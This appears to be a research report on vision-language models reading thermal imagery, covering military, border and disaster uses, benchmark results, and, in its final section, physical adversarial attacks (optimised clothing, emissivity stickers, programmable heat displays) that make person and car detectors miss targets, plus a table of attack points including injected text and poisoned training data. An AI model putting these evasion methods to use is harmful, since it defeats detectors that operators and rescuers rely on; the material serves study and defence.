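The best-documented military system with a language model is the Maven Smart System, which American forces use to gather intelligence and choose targets. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the United States used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran. Rozouvan reports in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* that NATO's version reached full operational capability on 22 June 2026.

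Maven divides the work between two kinds of model. Computer-vision models search satellite and drone video and put a yellow box around each possible target, which a person can then check. A language model works with these detections. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer of Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), said language models can take in thousands of detections and find patterns over time. In March 2026, Palantir, the company behind the platform, published an example in which another firm's AI supplied the detections and users could ask about them in ordinary language.

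Suppose a detector records the location, time and confidence score for each truck it detects. From thousands of these records, a language model could tell an analyst which roads carried more trucks this week than last. But the records contain no pixels, so the language model can't check the images for trucks the detector missed, and its counts will include any warm rocks the detector mistook for trucks. Anyone trying to deceive this system through the image has to fool the detector, and an attack designed for a VLM may not do that.

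Maven's language model so far has been Anthropic's Claude, which also accepts images. An analyst could in principle give it an infrared frame and ask what is in it, but CSIS describes no such use and does not mention infrared. Maven may also change models. After a dispute over the terms of use, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in 2026 and ordered Pentagon vendors to remove Claude from products used in their Pentagon work. Anthropic is contesting this in court.

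Figures for Maven's growth are weak evidence about VLM use because the platform has many functions, some of them administrative. It reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and CSIS estimates about 80,000 a year later, based on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. An anonymous NGA official estimated that language models increase the speed of targeting fivefold, in addition to a tenfold gain from computer vision, but the estimate does not cover how often the targets are right.

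NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes Maven's detections in images and video as already in military use, but lists search and reasoning with generative AI among the agency's objectives. Other announcements are harder to classify. Raft (2026), a defence contractor, announced a contract to supply US Central Command with "on-demand computer vision" for searching satellite images, watching ships and detecting drones. That phrase could mean that an operator types in a new kind of target, which would require a VLM, or that engineers can quickly train another detector.

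### Drones cut off from the cloud

A reconnaissance drone may lose its connection to its operator. *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, examines whether general-purpose models could run on drones in such conditions. The most capable models will probably have to run on computers elsewhere, which makes the drone dependent on a data link that an enemy can jam or exploit. A smaller model can run on the drone itself but can do less.

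A larger model needs more memory and usually takes longer to produce each token. At half a byte per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 4 gigabytes of memory, and one with a trillion needs about 500. In the simplest design, the chip reads every parameter from memory for each token. A chip that reads 100 gigabytes per second could then produce at most 25 tokens per second with the smaller model, so a 50-token description would take at least two seconds. With the larger model, even if it fitted in memory, each token would take at least five seconds. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, which makes them faster but doesn't reduce the memory they need. More memory and faster chips add weight and cost and drain the battery.

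GovAI forecasts that it will take at least one to three years before models as capable as today's best can fit on most drones, assuming current hardware limits and efficiency trends continue. This forecast covers only whether a drone could carry such a model, not when drones will be autonomous. GovAI treats speed and reliable performance as separate problems and finds that general-purpose models currently fall short on both. It expects large, expensive drones to carry capable models before small ones do, and recommends that the US military keep training large numbers of human pilots for the foreseeable future.

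If VLMs do arrive on military drones, they seem likelier to be used first for slow survey work than for interception. Delay matters less in reconnaissance than in an attack on a moving vehicle. A drone photographing a valley can usually spend ten seconds on each picture, and a person can check the answer before anyone acts on it. GovAI also expects militaries to accept less robust systems for lower-risk decisions, including non-lethal uses.

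Drones now mostly use what carnegieaisafety's *LLM-Powered Drones Could Reverse the "Democratization of Warfare"* calls "narrow" AI, in which the operator marks a target on the screen and the drone guides itself for the last stretch, when jamming is most dangerous. The article presents language models running on the drone as a future step. Companies have begun to demonstrate large models directing drones, but TechSpot quotes Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, on how hard it is to verify that such models behave reliably and securely. A short note from the Royal Australian Air Force states that general-purpose models do not meet battlefield requirements. A demonstration with a cooperative target and a clear view would not settle whether they do.

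The choice of model also affects how developers can adapt it to infrared. The leading American companies keep their models' parameters private, and GovAI points out that drone developers therefore cannot fine-tune these models on military data. Models with openly published parameters avoid this restriction, but the best of them are Chinese. Russian developers concentrate on adapting models for military and government applications rather than building large ones of their own, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. An opponent can also download an open model and use it as a surrogate for developing attacks, although fine-tuning on secret footage would make the fielded model somewhat different.

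### Borders and perimeters

Border surveillance has used detectors at scale for several years. In testimony to Congress, the US Department of Homeland Security reported more than 200 mobile surveillance towers along the border with Mexico (DHS, 2023). Computer-vision models on these towers flag possible threats to agents, who decide what to do. According to FedScoop, Customs and Border Protection also has a system that checks whether pictures from field cameras contain people. Neither task requires the model to handle language.

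Other programmes provide more direct evidence of infrared use. *Border Patrol Wants Advanced AI to Spy on American Cities*, an Intercept article reprinted by Reader Supported News, quotes DHS's 2024 list of AI uses on RAPTOR, a programme that applies AI to radar, infrared and video at US borders. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Waterways Automated Vessel Information* describes a detector for visible and infrared video that distinguishes ferries, fishing vessels, pleasure craft and jet skis while the camera pans. The laboratory says the detector has been deployed for border monitoring, which probably makes it the clearest example here of a fielded detector on infrared imagery.

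Such systems can have serious consequences even without a language component. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) reports that DHS classified 35 of its law-enforcement uses of AI in 2025 as "high impact". The category is for systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, and it includes many systems other than cameras.

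Private sites can buy similar technology. SecurityInfoWatch's *Prism C-UAS from Teledyne-FLIR* (2026) describes a product that combines thermal imaging with AI to detect and track drones. Control rooms can also buy VLMs. *Vision language models for public safety assessments*, by the vendor visionplatform.ai, describes one that runs on the customer's own computers, helps sort alarms and lets staff search recorded video in plain language. This vendor's account of its own product does not establish that a control room uses the model on thermal video. A buyer's contract or acceptance test would be much better evidence.

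Sorting alarms with a VLM is sensible, because a thermal detector at a fence may react to every fox. In an invented example, a site has 200 alarms a night, two of them caused by intruders, and a VLM reviews each clip. If it correctly dismisses 95 per cent of the false alarms, the guards have about 10 to check instead of 198. But if it also wrongly dismisses 5 per cent of the real ones, the guards miss one in twenty of the intruders the detector found. They would notice the drop in false alarms on the first night, but might not notice the missed intruders for months.

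### Fires and other disasters

Satellite fire detection can work without a neural network. The method described earlier, which compares two infrared channels, needs only two readings per pixel. A fire that covers a thousandth of a pixel has no outline for a VLM to describe, so a VLM would be of little help in finding it. A VLM could help later, for instance by using a list of hot pixels and a map to identify which villages lie downwind.

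Drones fly close enough for their cameras to show shapes, and more of the work with them involves learned models. Baydemir concludes that deep-learning models small enough to run on or near the drone can detect wildfires in real time, but warns that mature components alone do not make a system ready for operations. Such a system would also require common benchmarks, better ways to combine different sensors, and tests of the whole chain from detection to firefighting under extreme conditions. Baydemir favours an arrangement in which machines handle perception and local planning and report exceptions, while operators keep the power to approve and override.

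Language seems well suited to reporting exceptions. A message that a hot spot has appeared outside the fire line, 200 metres north of a road, is more useful over the radio than a box on a screen. Search and rescue has a similar need, since disasters produce scenes that nobody listed in advance. A detector can find a warm person, but a rescuer may also want to know whether the person is on a roof, is moving, or is cut off by water. A VLM can take such questions as input, though it may not answer them correctly from a thermal image.

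The table sorts the main examples. "Not established" means that the public description does not settle the point.

| System | Status | Infrared input | What analyses the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Army target recognition against drones | On trial | Yes | Probably a closed-set detector |
| Vezha, Ukraine | Fielded | Not established | Target detector |
| Maven, United States and NATO | Fielded | Not established | Detectors; in the US system, a language model queries the results |
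| Waterways vessel detector | Fielded | Yes | Closed-set detector |
| Ukraine footage from Enabled Intelligence | Offered as training data | Yes, in part | No model named |
| Raft's contract with US Central Command | Announced | Not established | Not established |
| Prism C-UAS | Announced | Yes | Drone detector and tracker |
| visionplatform.ai | Announced | Not established | VLM |
| General-purpose models directing drones | Research | Not established | General-purpose models |

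### What an operator gains from language

Searching image archives may be the most immediate benefit of vision-language models. CSIS cites a 2022 estimate by the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. A closed-set detector finds only the kinds of objects it was trained on, so when an analyst becomes interested in something new, such as pontoon bridges, someone has to retrain the detector and rerun it on the whole archive.

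With a CLIP-style model, the computer can store an embedding for each sampled frame in advance. A two-hour flight sampled once a second gives 7,200 embeddings. When the analyst types "a pontoon bridge across a river", the model embeds only that phrase, and the computer ranks the frames by cosine similarity in a fraction of a second. MathWorks' *Automatically Search and Label Video Frames Using VLMs* demonstrates this kind of search on aerial video. CLIP first selects frames, and a small generative VLM called Moondream refines the selection. Grounding DINO, a detector that takes a written phrase instead of a fixed list, then draws boxes around the objects, and another model traces their outlines. This developer tutorial shows that the tools are easy to obtain, but it isn't evidence that an agency uses them.

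Colour words can mislead this kind of search when the imagery is infrared. If the display shows hot objects as white, a search for "a white van" may favour a van with a warm engine over one with white paint. An operator who knows how thermal cameras work would avoid that phrase, but plain-language search is attractive because it requires less training.

Summaries also save time by condensing an eight-hour watch into a paragraph for the next shift. But if the paragraph does not mention the north fence, the reader cannot tell whether nothing happened there or the model left something out. Linking each sentence to the original frames would let the reader check what the summary says, but would not help them find omissions.

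### What stays out of public view

Secrecy limits this evidence. The Army withheld the units, dates and threats involved in its Middle East trial, citing the contest between its defences and adversaries trying to evade them. Kant did not disclose the sources of the Ukrainian footage, and CSIS relied partly on unpublished Palantir documents. DHS publishes an inventory of its AI uses, but the *Glossary* of an independent website for exploring it quotes the department as saying that the inventory covers only "unclassified and non-sensitive" uses. The lack of a public record is therefore weak evidence that these systems are not in use, especially by intelligence agencies.

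Some use may also leave no procurement record of its own. CSIS reports that SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to provide their technology on the Pentagon's classified networks. These companies' general-purpose models accept images, so an analyst with access to one could upload a thermal frame and ask about it without anyone having bought or tested an infrared VLM. This may already be happening, but no source cited here documents it.

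## How well do these models read thermal images when nobody interferes?

A good general-purpose VLM usually identifies the kind of scene in a clear thermal image correctly, but it is much less reliable at counting people or judging which of two surfaces is warmer. Further training on infrared images roughly halves some of these errors. However, most of the evidence comes from street and indoor images, and from questions similar to those the models were trained on.

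### Where the captions come from

CLIP learned from hundreds of millions of captioned photographs from the web, but few people post thermal images with descriptions. Public infrared datasets mostly contain labels and bounding boxes for training detectors rather than captions. *T-CLIP* (Qazi, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) mentions one dataset in which every image has the same caption, "An infrared thermal image". Developers therefore have to produce the captions themselves, and some also produce the images.

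Infrared-LLaVA, an infrared VLM from 2024, was trained on Infrared-COCO, a set of ordinary photographs that software had converted to look like infrared images. Each photograph's existing description can be reused for the converted image. Cao, Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *IRGPT*, count 118,000 images in Infrared-LLaVA's first training stage and object that synthesised images lack authenticity. The objection is sound, because temperature can't be determined from an ordinary photograph. Two parked cars can look identical in daylight even if one has just arrived and its engine is still hot. The converted images therefore contain guessed temperatures, and the VLM learns from them as if a camera had measured them.

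Cao and colleagues collected real infrared images instead. Their dataset has more than 260,000 image-text pairs, drawn from 63 public collections. For about 84,000 of the images, they had a visible-light photograph of the same scene. They used software to brighten any photographs that were too dark, had a language model describe each photograph, and adapted the descriptions to the infrared images. For another 106,000 pairs, a program turned existing labels into sentences, which keeps the text accurate but makes it repetitive.

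A description written from a photograph can mention things that the infrared image doesn't show and omit heat that is visible only in infrared. To fill in the missing heat, Qazi and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a large open VLM, only the colour photograph and asked it to infer what would probably be warm, such as the engine of a moving car. All the resulting object-level captions mention heat signatures, but that result comes from a keyword count, which can't establish whether the heat was really there.

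*DUALVISION* (2026) describes a method for captioning infrared images directly. A language model compared each caption with a description of the matching colour photograph, allowing for what infrared cannot show. It rated 86.7 per cent of the captions good or very good for accuracy, but only about half scored similarly for detail. Sparse captions may be appropriate for infrared images, since they lack so much texture.

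### Small changes to an existing model

A few hundred thousand pairs are far too few to train a capable VLM from the beginning, so developers start with one that already handles photographs. Many of them use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters alone and learns a small correction to them. Where a layer of the model multiplies its input by a matrix *W*, the adapted layer multiplies it by

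*W* + *B* · *A*

where *B* is tall and narrow and *A* is short and wide. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, the two together hold about 131,000, or 0.8 per cent as many. This makes training cheap and limits how much the model forgets.

Cao and colleagues built IRGPT from InternVL2-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. In the first stage, they trained the image encoder and the projector on captioned infrared images. They started with easier examples, which were images that resemble photographs, as near-infrared ones do, and images whose captions already matched them well. In the second stage, they trained the projector further and adapted the language model with LoRA on questions and answers. The table shows what each stage contributed on two of their nine tasks.

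| Training on top of InternVL2-8B | Recognising the target, four options | Counting vehicles from above, mean error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.7% | 21.8 vehicles |
| Infrared captions only | 86.3% | 13.3 vehicles |
| Practice questions only | 97.8% | 1.5 vehicles |
| Both | 99.8% | 0.25 vehicles |

Most of the improvement came from the practice questions. Some of that gain may come from learning the expected answer format. The practice and test questions come from the same collection, so the near-perfect scores may not hold for a new camera or landscape. The order of the examples also mattered. When the researchers presented the hardest examples first, the finished model did worse overall than InternVL2-8B with the practice questions alone.

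More recent adapted models do better than Infrared-LLaVA on its own benchmark, which includes counting from the air and recognising objects. *Beyond Omni* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that its 9-billion-parameter model, UniSense, scores 70.2 per cent without training on that benchmark and 89.9 per cent with it. The corresponding figures for Infrared-LLaVA are 56.6 and 79.0. UniSense keeps its language model frozen and adds small modules that are active only for a particular sensor, including thermal cameras. It is also built on Qwen3.5, a much newer model than the one behind Infrared-LLaVA, so the comparison cannot show how much of the improvement comes from UniSense's design and how much from the newer model.

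CLIP-style models start from a much lower level. Qazi and colleagues tested whether CLIP could match 2,252 thermal street images with their captions. It ranked the right match first in 0.3 per cent of cases, or about seven times, where chance would give one. After adaptation, the figure rose to 7.8 per cent. The test is hard because many images show similar roads and probably have similar captions. An analyst searching an archive for "a pontoon bridge" needs only one good frame among the first few results. Even so, these figures give little reason to trust unadapted CLIP to make fine distinctions when searching thermal video.

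Qazi and colleagues also found that descriptions of the whole scene and descriptions of individual warm objects interfered with each other in training, so they trained two separate LoRA corrections and combined the results. Searches for "a wet road at night" and "a car with a warm engine" seem to need different features, which may be one reason simply fine-tuning CLIP on thermal captions gives disappointing results.

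### Counting people and estimating temperature

VLMs did poorly on an early benchmark, *RGB-Th-Bench* (Moshtaghi, Khajavi and Pajarinen, 2025), which tested 19 of them on 1,624 yes-or-no questions about 29 scenes. Half the questions were about a colour photograph alone, and half were about the photograph paired with a thermal image. The best model on the pairs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answered 67.3 per cent correctly, where guessing would give 50. The questions were grouped in fours, each group testing one skill on one scene, and the model got all four right in only 17.2 per cent of groups. The scenes were homes and industrial sites with problems such as poor insulation or overheating, and the researchers deliberately left out surveillance and military uses.

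Shrivastava and colleagues tested 25 models with ThermEval, a much larger benchmark of about 55,000 questions in seven tasks. The tasks start with telling thermal images from colour ones, move on to counting people and reading the temperature scale beside the picture, and end with comparing and estimating temperatures. The images for the first three tasks are street scenes from two public collections. For the other four, the researchers photographed 35 adults in and around their institute with a camera that recorded a temperature for every pixel.

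Most of the recent models could tell thermal from colour images at least 96 per cent of the time, about as often as people. Changing the false colours of the thermal images hardly affected these models, but the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5, an older model, fell from 68 to 44 per cent on one of the collections. Adding a short description of thermal images to the question raised Qwen2.5-VL's score on that collection from 71 to 96 per cent. Similar help did little to improve temperature estimates and often made them worse.

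The paper contradicts itself about fine-tuning. Its abstract says that prompting and fine-tuning brought only marginal gains, while its introduction reports near-human performance on several tasks. The scores below resolve the contradiction for the one model that the researchers fine-tuned. A dash marks a score they don't give.

| Task | Qwen2.5-VL | After fine-tuning | Gemini 3 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
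| Thermal or colour image? | 99% | 100% | – | 97% |
| Counting people, road scenes (mean error) | 3.55 | 1.85 | – | 1.73 |
| Counting people, elevated street views (mean error) | 0.89 | 0.55 | – | 0.30 |
| Temperature at a marked point (mean error) | 2.9 °C | 1.6 °C | 1.9 °C | 2.7 °C |
| Temperature of a body region (mean error) | 2.1 °C | 1.0 °C | 1.5 °C | 2.0 °C |
| Ordering three body parts by warmth | 32% | 56% | 61% | 54% |
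| Comparing the same body part on two people | 44% | 58% | 74% | 84% |

The introduction is right. Better prompts brought only marginal gains on the harder tasks. Fine-tuning roughly halved the errors in counting on road scenes and in estimating temperature, and the model then estimated temperature better than people did. The clear exception was comparing two people, where the fine-tuned model stayed far below human level and not much above the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

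That exception is odd, because the comparison only requires judging which of two patches is brighter on the scale. A model that can estimate a temperature to within a degree should often be able to do this. One possible explanation is that the model has partly learned the usual temperature of a forehead or a chest. This would help it estimate temperatures and rank the parts of one body, but would not help it decide which of two foreheads is warmer.

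Some models clearly gave default answers. Shrivastava and colleagues found that MiniCPM-V 2.6 and the 8-billion-parameter InternVL 3 occasionally gave a fixed value regardless of the image, such as 37 °C, normal body temperature. The same InternVL model often answered "11" when it could not count the people. Such defaults can be hard to notice in an average score. If the chest is at 34 °C in one picture and 36 °C in another, a model that always answers 35 °C is wrong by one degree each time, which would beat the human average in the table without any use of the image.

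ChartGemma, a model for reading charts, seems to have relied partly on knowledge of the human body, rather than on the image alone, to estimate body temperatures. It scored 50 per cent at telling thermal from colour images, the same as guessing, yet its average error on body regions was only 2.3 °C. When asked for the temperature at given coordinates, where such knowledge helps less, its average error was 13.7 °C.

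The researchers point out that errors of one or two degrees rule out fever screening, but such errors would matter little to someone looking for survivors. Miscounting people would be more serious in that search. On the road scenes, even humans miscounted by 1.7 on average, mostly in pictures where many bodies overlapped. Both models and humans counted almost perfectly when there were only a few people and they stood apart. A rescue team could therefore trust a report of one person on a roof more than a report of fourteen.

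### Recognising scenes and locating objects

Temperature estimates are a small part of what operators want from a VLM. *IF-Bench* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of skills with 680 multiple-choice questions about 499 infrared images from 23 collections. Qwen2.5-VL-72B drafted most of the questions, and people, including specialists in infrared imaging, then corrected or discarded the bad ones. Each model answered each question eight times, in English and Chinese and with the options in four orders, so that favouring the first option would not help. Random guessing would get 25 per cent of answers right.

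The test covered more than 40 models. The best, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-Vision-1.6, averaged 84.2 per cent, and the best open model averaged 83.9. Scores varied widely by skill. Doubao scored 92 per cent at recognising the type of scene, 69 at judging how objects were placed relative to one another, and 63 at counting. Larger models generally did better, especially at counting. Reasoning at length before answering added only 0.3 points on average. It helped with thermal questions but made models worse at locating objects.

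Questions about the causes of thermal patterns were easier than questions about the patterns themselves. One version of Qwen3-VL scored 98 per cent on questions about causes, such as why everyone in a picture has a similar heat signature, but only 69 per cent on questions about patterns, such as which area is warmest. A model can often pick the most plausible cause from general knowledge and the wording of the options, so a good explanation of a hot spot is weak evidence that the model has located it correctly.

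Huang and colleagues later tested 11 models on the same questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash both scored 86.2 per cent, and GPT-5.5 scored 82.8. These scores aren't strictly comparable with those from the first study, because Huang and colleagues also required each model to explain its answer in a fixed format. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored almost the same in both studies (71.1 per cent, then 71.0), but the small InternVL3-1B rose from 43.0 to 54.3. The Gemini models' two-point lead over Doubao is therefore uncertain. UniSense, which Xiong and colleagues adapted to infrared, scored 81.0, which is strong for its size but below several general-purpose models without such adaptation.

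This benchmark's images are also better than many an operator would have. Zhang and colleagues left out images less than 200 pixels wide or high and removed others of poor quality by hand. Models would presumably score lower on images blurred by fog or taken near thermal crossover.

### Whether a correct answer rests on heat

A model can choose the right option for reasons unrelated to the thermal image. Huang and colleagues tried to measure how often this happens. They required each model to give its answer, an explanation, a list of evidence and a statement of uncertainty. Each item of evidence had to name an object, its place in the image and a thermal cue, such as "brighter than the ground behind it".

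Two judges, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then graded the explanations. They gave each one two scores from 0 to 3, one for its thermal evidence and one for how precisely it pointed to an object and a region. They also flagged any use of colour, material or texture to support a thermal conclusion. An explanation passed if it scored at least 2 for precision and had no flag. For questions specifically about heat, it also needed at least 2 for thermal evidence.

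On average across the 11 models, 36.9 per cent of a model's correct answers failed this test. The weak models raise that average. Of all the models' correct answers combined, about 33 per cent failed. The failure rate was 4 per cent for GPT-5.5, 18 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 88 per cent for InternVL3-1B. It also varied with the type of question.

| Type of question | Correct answers, all 11 models | Share of those that failed the test |
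|---|---|---|
| Type of scene | 92% | 49% |
| Everyday reasoning about objects | 79% | 47% |
| Locating an object | 69% | 25% |
| Finding warm or cold areas | 62% | 13% |
| Counting | 51% | 22% |

The failures were most common where a model could answer from the layout of the scene. Some of these barely count as failures in practice, because a row of buildings along a road is good evidence of a city street, and its outline appears in a thermal image as well as in a photograph. Answers that cite the colour of a vehicle in a greyscale thermal image are more worrying, because the image contains no such evidence. The judges found that 46 per cent of the failed explanations relied on a visible-light cue such as colour.

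Both judges were also among the models tested, which risked favouritism. To reduce this, the researchers accepted a pass or a flag only if both judges agreed. They also compared the results with a person's judgements on 48 items and found high agreement, though a larger human check would give more confidence. Even a reliable judge cannot tell from a written explanation how the model reached its answer, because the explanation need not describe that process. The model may have used the heat and mentioned only the shape, or the reverse.

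The same limit applies to the remedy that Huang and colleagues propose. Their system criticises an explanation and has it rewritten with proper thermal evidence, while the answer stays the same. In a trial with four small models, the share of correct answers with acceptable explanations rose from 87.5 to 93.9 per cent. But the rewriting cannot make the original answer any more dependent on heat. An operator who reads the improved text might trust a lucky guess more than before. (Under attack, models have also reported thermal evidence that was false.)

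### Adding a visible-light picture

If VLMs are better at photographs, making infrared images look like photographs may help. Zhang and colleagues used an image-editing model to turn each infrared image into an artificial colour photograph, then showed the VLM both images with a short note about infrared. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score rose from 71.1 to 74.2 per cent, while the largest model they tried gained less than one point. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B received only the artificial photograph, its score on finding warm areas fell from 59 to 50 per cent.

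Huang and colleagues repeated the second arrangement, withholding the infrared image, with all 11 of their models. Average accuracy fell only from 71.6 to 70.0 per cent. The score for thermal evidence fell by about half, as expected, since the models had no thermal image to cite. The steady accuracy shows that many of the benchmark's questions can be answered from outlines and layout. A good score on IF-Bench is therefore mainly evidence that a model recognises scenes and objects in infrared images, and only partly evidence that it understands heat.

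A real photograph taken at the same moment is safer than an artificial one, since it adds information instead of guesses. Thushara, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Thermo-VL*, adapted an open model called Molmo-7B to use such pairs. Their model computes features for each small patch of both pictures and combines them as

combined = visible + *α* · correction

where the correction comes from the thermal image, the photograph and the user's question. The factor *α* lies between 0 and 1 and can differ for every patch. On a dark path it can be large where the thermal image shows a person, and small where the photograph is already clear. The researchers left the original photograph encoder and language model unchanged, which protects what the model could do before. They trained the new parts on 19,500 image pairs, some of them with synthesised thermal images.

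They then tested the model on about 15,000 yes-or-no questions.

| Input | Molmo-7B | Thermo-VL | Best other model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 88.7% | 88.7% | 90.0% |
| Thermal image only | 81.2% | 82.2% | 86.3% |
| Both | 75.8% | 89.0% | 85.9% |

Nearly all of Thermo-VL's gain over Molmo is on paired input. With a thermal image alone, it scores only one point higher than Molmo and four points lower than Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which these researchers had not trained on thermal images. The 13-point gain on pairs may overstate the improvement, because Molmo received the two pictures one after the other, which it had not been trained for here, and may have handled them poorly as a result. Thermo-VL leads LLaVA-NeXT, the best unadapted model on pairs, by three points. On the older benchmark by Moshtaghi and colleagues, Thermo-VL scored 69.2 per cent on pairs, compared with 67.3 for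 the best model of early 2025.

This kind of adaptation therefore offers little for a night camera that records only heat, but it looks more promising for a drone with both cameras, provided the pictures line up. Thushara and colleagues assume exact alignment and did not test what happens when it fails or one camera stops working. *DUALVISION* includes a test on photographs degraded by darkness, blur and fog at four levels of severity, but leaves the infrared image unaltered. That is realistic for darkness, but dense fog would also weaken the thermal image, so fog results from such a test are likely to be too optimistic.

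### Newer models and the view from above

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are the newest general-purpose models with thermal scores in these studies. The studies do not include the strongest public models of December 2026, which are Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. ThermEval, IF-Bench and the tests by Huang and colleagues include no scores for earlier Claude models either, although Claude has been the language model in Maven.

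Older scores may considerably underestimate newer models. In tests by Shrivastava and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro misjudged the temperature at a marked point by 3.3 °C on average and Gemini 3 Pro by 1.9 °C. Their scores for comparing two people were 57 and 74 per cent respectively. Progress in recognising scenes and objects has been slower on IF-Bench, where the best models already scored above 80 per cent in 2025. It would be unwise to assume that a new model shares an older one's mistakes, or has overcome them, without testing it on thermal images.

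Street and indoor pictures are a poor substitute for aerial ones, mainly because people and objects look much smaller from the air. At the drone height given earlier, 81.5 m, an object one metre long spans ten pixels, so a person seen from directly above, about half a metre across the shoulders, spans five. Thermo-VL's image encoder divides a picture into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, so the whole person would fit inside one patch. In pre-training, the researchers also shrank every picture to 224 by 224 pixels, which would leave a person in a 640-pixel-wide drone frame less than two pixels across. Many newer models accept larger images and lose less detail.

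A person's shape also changes with the viewing angle. A standing person seen from the street has a head and legs, but from above is only a small warm oval that could be a sheep or a sunlit rock. Raising the camera moderately seems to cause no great difficulty, since models made smaller counting errors on the elevated street views in ThermEval than on the road scenes, but the number of people in the images also differed. A model that miscounts people in clear street images is unlikely to do better with drone images, but accurate counts in street images don't show that it would do well with them.

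The most direct evidence comes from Cao and colleagues, who tested five general models on counting vehicles in drone images of roads and car parks. Without training on the task, the models' average errors ranged from 18 to 42 vehicles. After training, all five had average errors of less than two. An agency with a few thousand labelled images from its own drones could probably get similar improvements on a similar task. However, vehicles in a car park are large, regular and often clearly warmer or colder than the asphalt, which makes them much easier to count than people scattered over a hillside of sun-warmed rocks.

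## How can an opponent change what a thermal system sees?

An opponent can interfere with the scene, the sensor, the image in transit or storage, the training data, or the text given to the model. Most published evidence on thermal systems concerns the scene, which is also where armies deceive each other in practice.

| Point of access | What the opponent needs | Where it has worked |
|---|---|---|
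| Scene | Control of an object or place in view; for an optimised pattern, also a model to prepare it on | Patterns in the laboratory and small outdoor tests; decoys in the field |
| Sensor | A line of sight to the camera, or physical access to it | In the field against heat-seeking missiles; no test on an infrared image model cited here |
| Image in transit or storage | A way to alter the video link or the files, and usually a surrogate | In the laboratory, on infrared images |
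| Training data | A way to get images or labels into a collection before training | In the laboratory, with ordinary photographs |
| Text given to the model | A way to add words to the question, the instructions or an attached document | In the laboratory and in general-purpose products; no infrared test cited here |

### Patterns that hide people and cars

Thermal nets and cloaks reduce the contrast that any observer could use. The experiments below have a narrower aim, which is to make a closed-set detector miss someone whose heat is still largely visible. The designer pastes a simulated pattern onto the people in many thermal images and adjusts it to minimise

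the average of *c*(image + pattern) over all the images, poses and distances

where *c* is the detector's confidence that there is a person at that spot. Because of the averaging, the resulting pattern is universal.

*Infrared Invisible Clothing* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2022) describes a garment that appears to a thermal camera as a pattern of warm and cold squares. An earlier device, a board of small heat sources, had worked only from one side, usually the front. The researchers had white-box access to YOLOv3, a common detector that they had trained further on thermal street images. Five volunteers wore four kinds of clothing in turn and turned on the spot 3, 5 and 7 m from a camera. The optimised garment lowered the detector's average precision, a score that reflects both missed people and false alarms, by 65 per cent. The same squares in random positions lowered it by 28 per cent, a garment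 insulated all over by 23 per cent, and ordinary clothes by 4 per cent.

The fully insulated garment blocked the most heat but was far less effective than the optimised one. A cold torso with a warm head and legs still has the outline of a person, while the optimised squares seem to disrupt the features that the detector relies on. When the wearer faced the camera at distances of 3 to 7 m, the detector missed them in more than 80 per cent of frames. Beyond 7 m, the attack's success rate fell faster.

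Two designs from 2023 used simpler shapes. One, described in the survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), used wearable blocks that make parts of the body look hotter or colder. The other used a cold patch with an optimised outline and position. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers*, ran the published code for the cold patch and found that it optimised a new pattern for each image rather than one pattern for all images.

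Their own stickers were universal and changed the emissivity of a car's surface instead of its temperature. In tests on two real cars with their engines running, another detector, Faster R-CNN, missed the car in 91.5 per cent of images with these stickers, 6.2 per cent with randomly shaped stickers and 0.7 per cent with no stickers. However, both cars were the same model, and the researchers had optimised the pattern on a three-dimensional model of it. The camera stood on a tripod 1 to 2 m high. The researchers tested views from above, such as a drone's, only in simulation and on toy-sized cars.

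Li, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *AdvDisplay*, built a display that a person holds, made of cells whose temperature can be set individually. If one pattern fails, the user can load another. The attack needed only black-box access to the detector, YOLOv5. A search program submitted images with candidate patterns, read the detector's confidence scores, then kept the best patterns and varied them. In a test with one volunteer, the detector missed the person 96.1 per cent of the time at 2 m from the camera and about 42 per cent of the time at 5 m.

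In simulation, on street images of many different people, the same design made the detector miss only 48 per cent of them, so the 96 per cent is not a general success rate. Results also vary between laboratories. The squares from the 2022 clothing cut YOLOv3's average precision from 100 to 12 per cent in their designers' own simulation, but when Li and colleagues tried that attack on YOLOv5, average precision was still 64 per cent. The detector, the images and the size of the pattern can all affect the comparison, and each team has some interest in its own method doing best.

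An opponent's success depends partly on knowing which detector is in use. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, tested a newer garment designed to evade YOLOv9. That detector missed the wearer in 80 per cent of indoor images and 77 per cent of outdoor ones, compared with 7 and 8 per cent for people in ordinary clothes. The garment succeeded only 50 per cent of the time against YOLOv8, a close relative, and 19 per cent against DINO, which has a different design. A second garment, designed to evade three detectors at once, raised these figures to 68 and 57 per cent. An opponent who can only guess which detector is in use would do better to design for several, though the wearer would still be detected in a large share of images.

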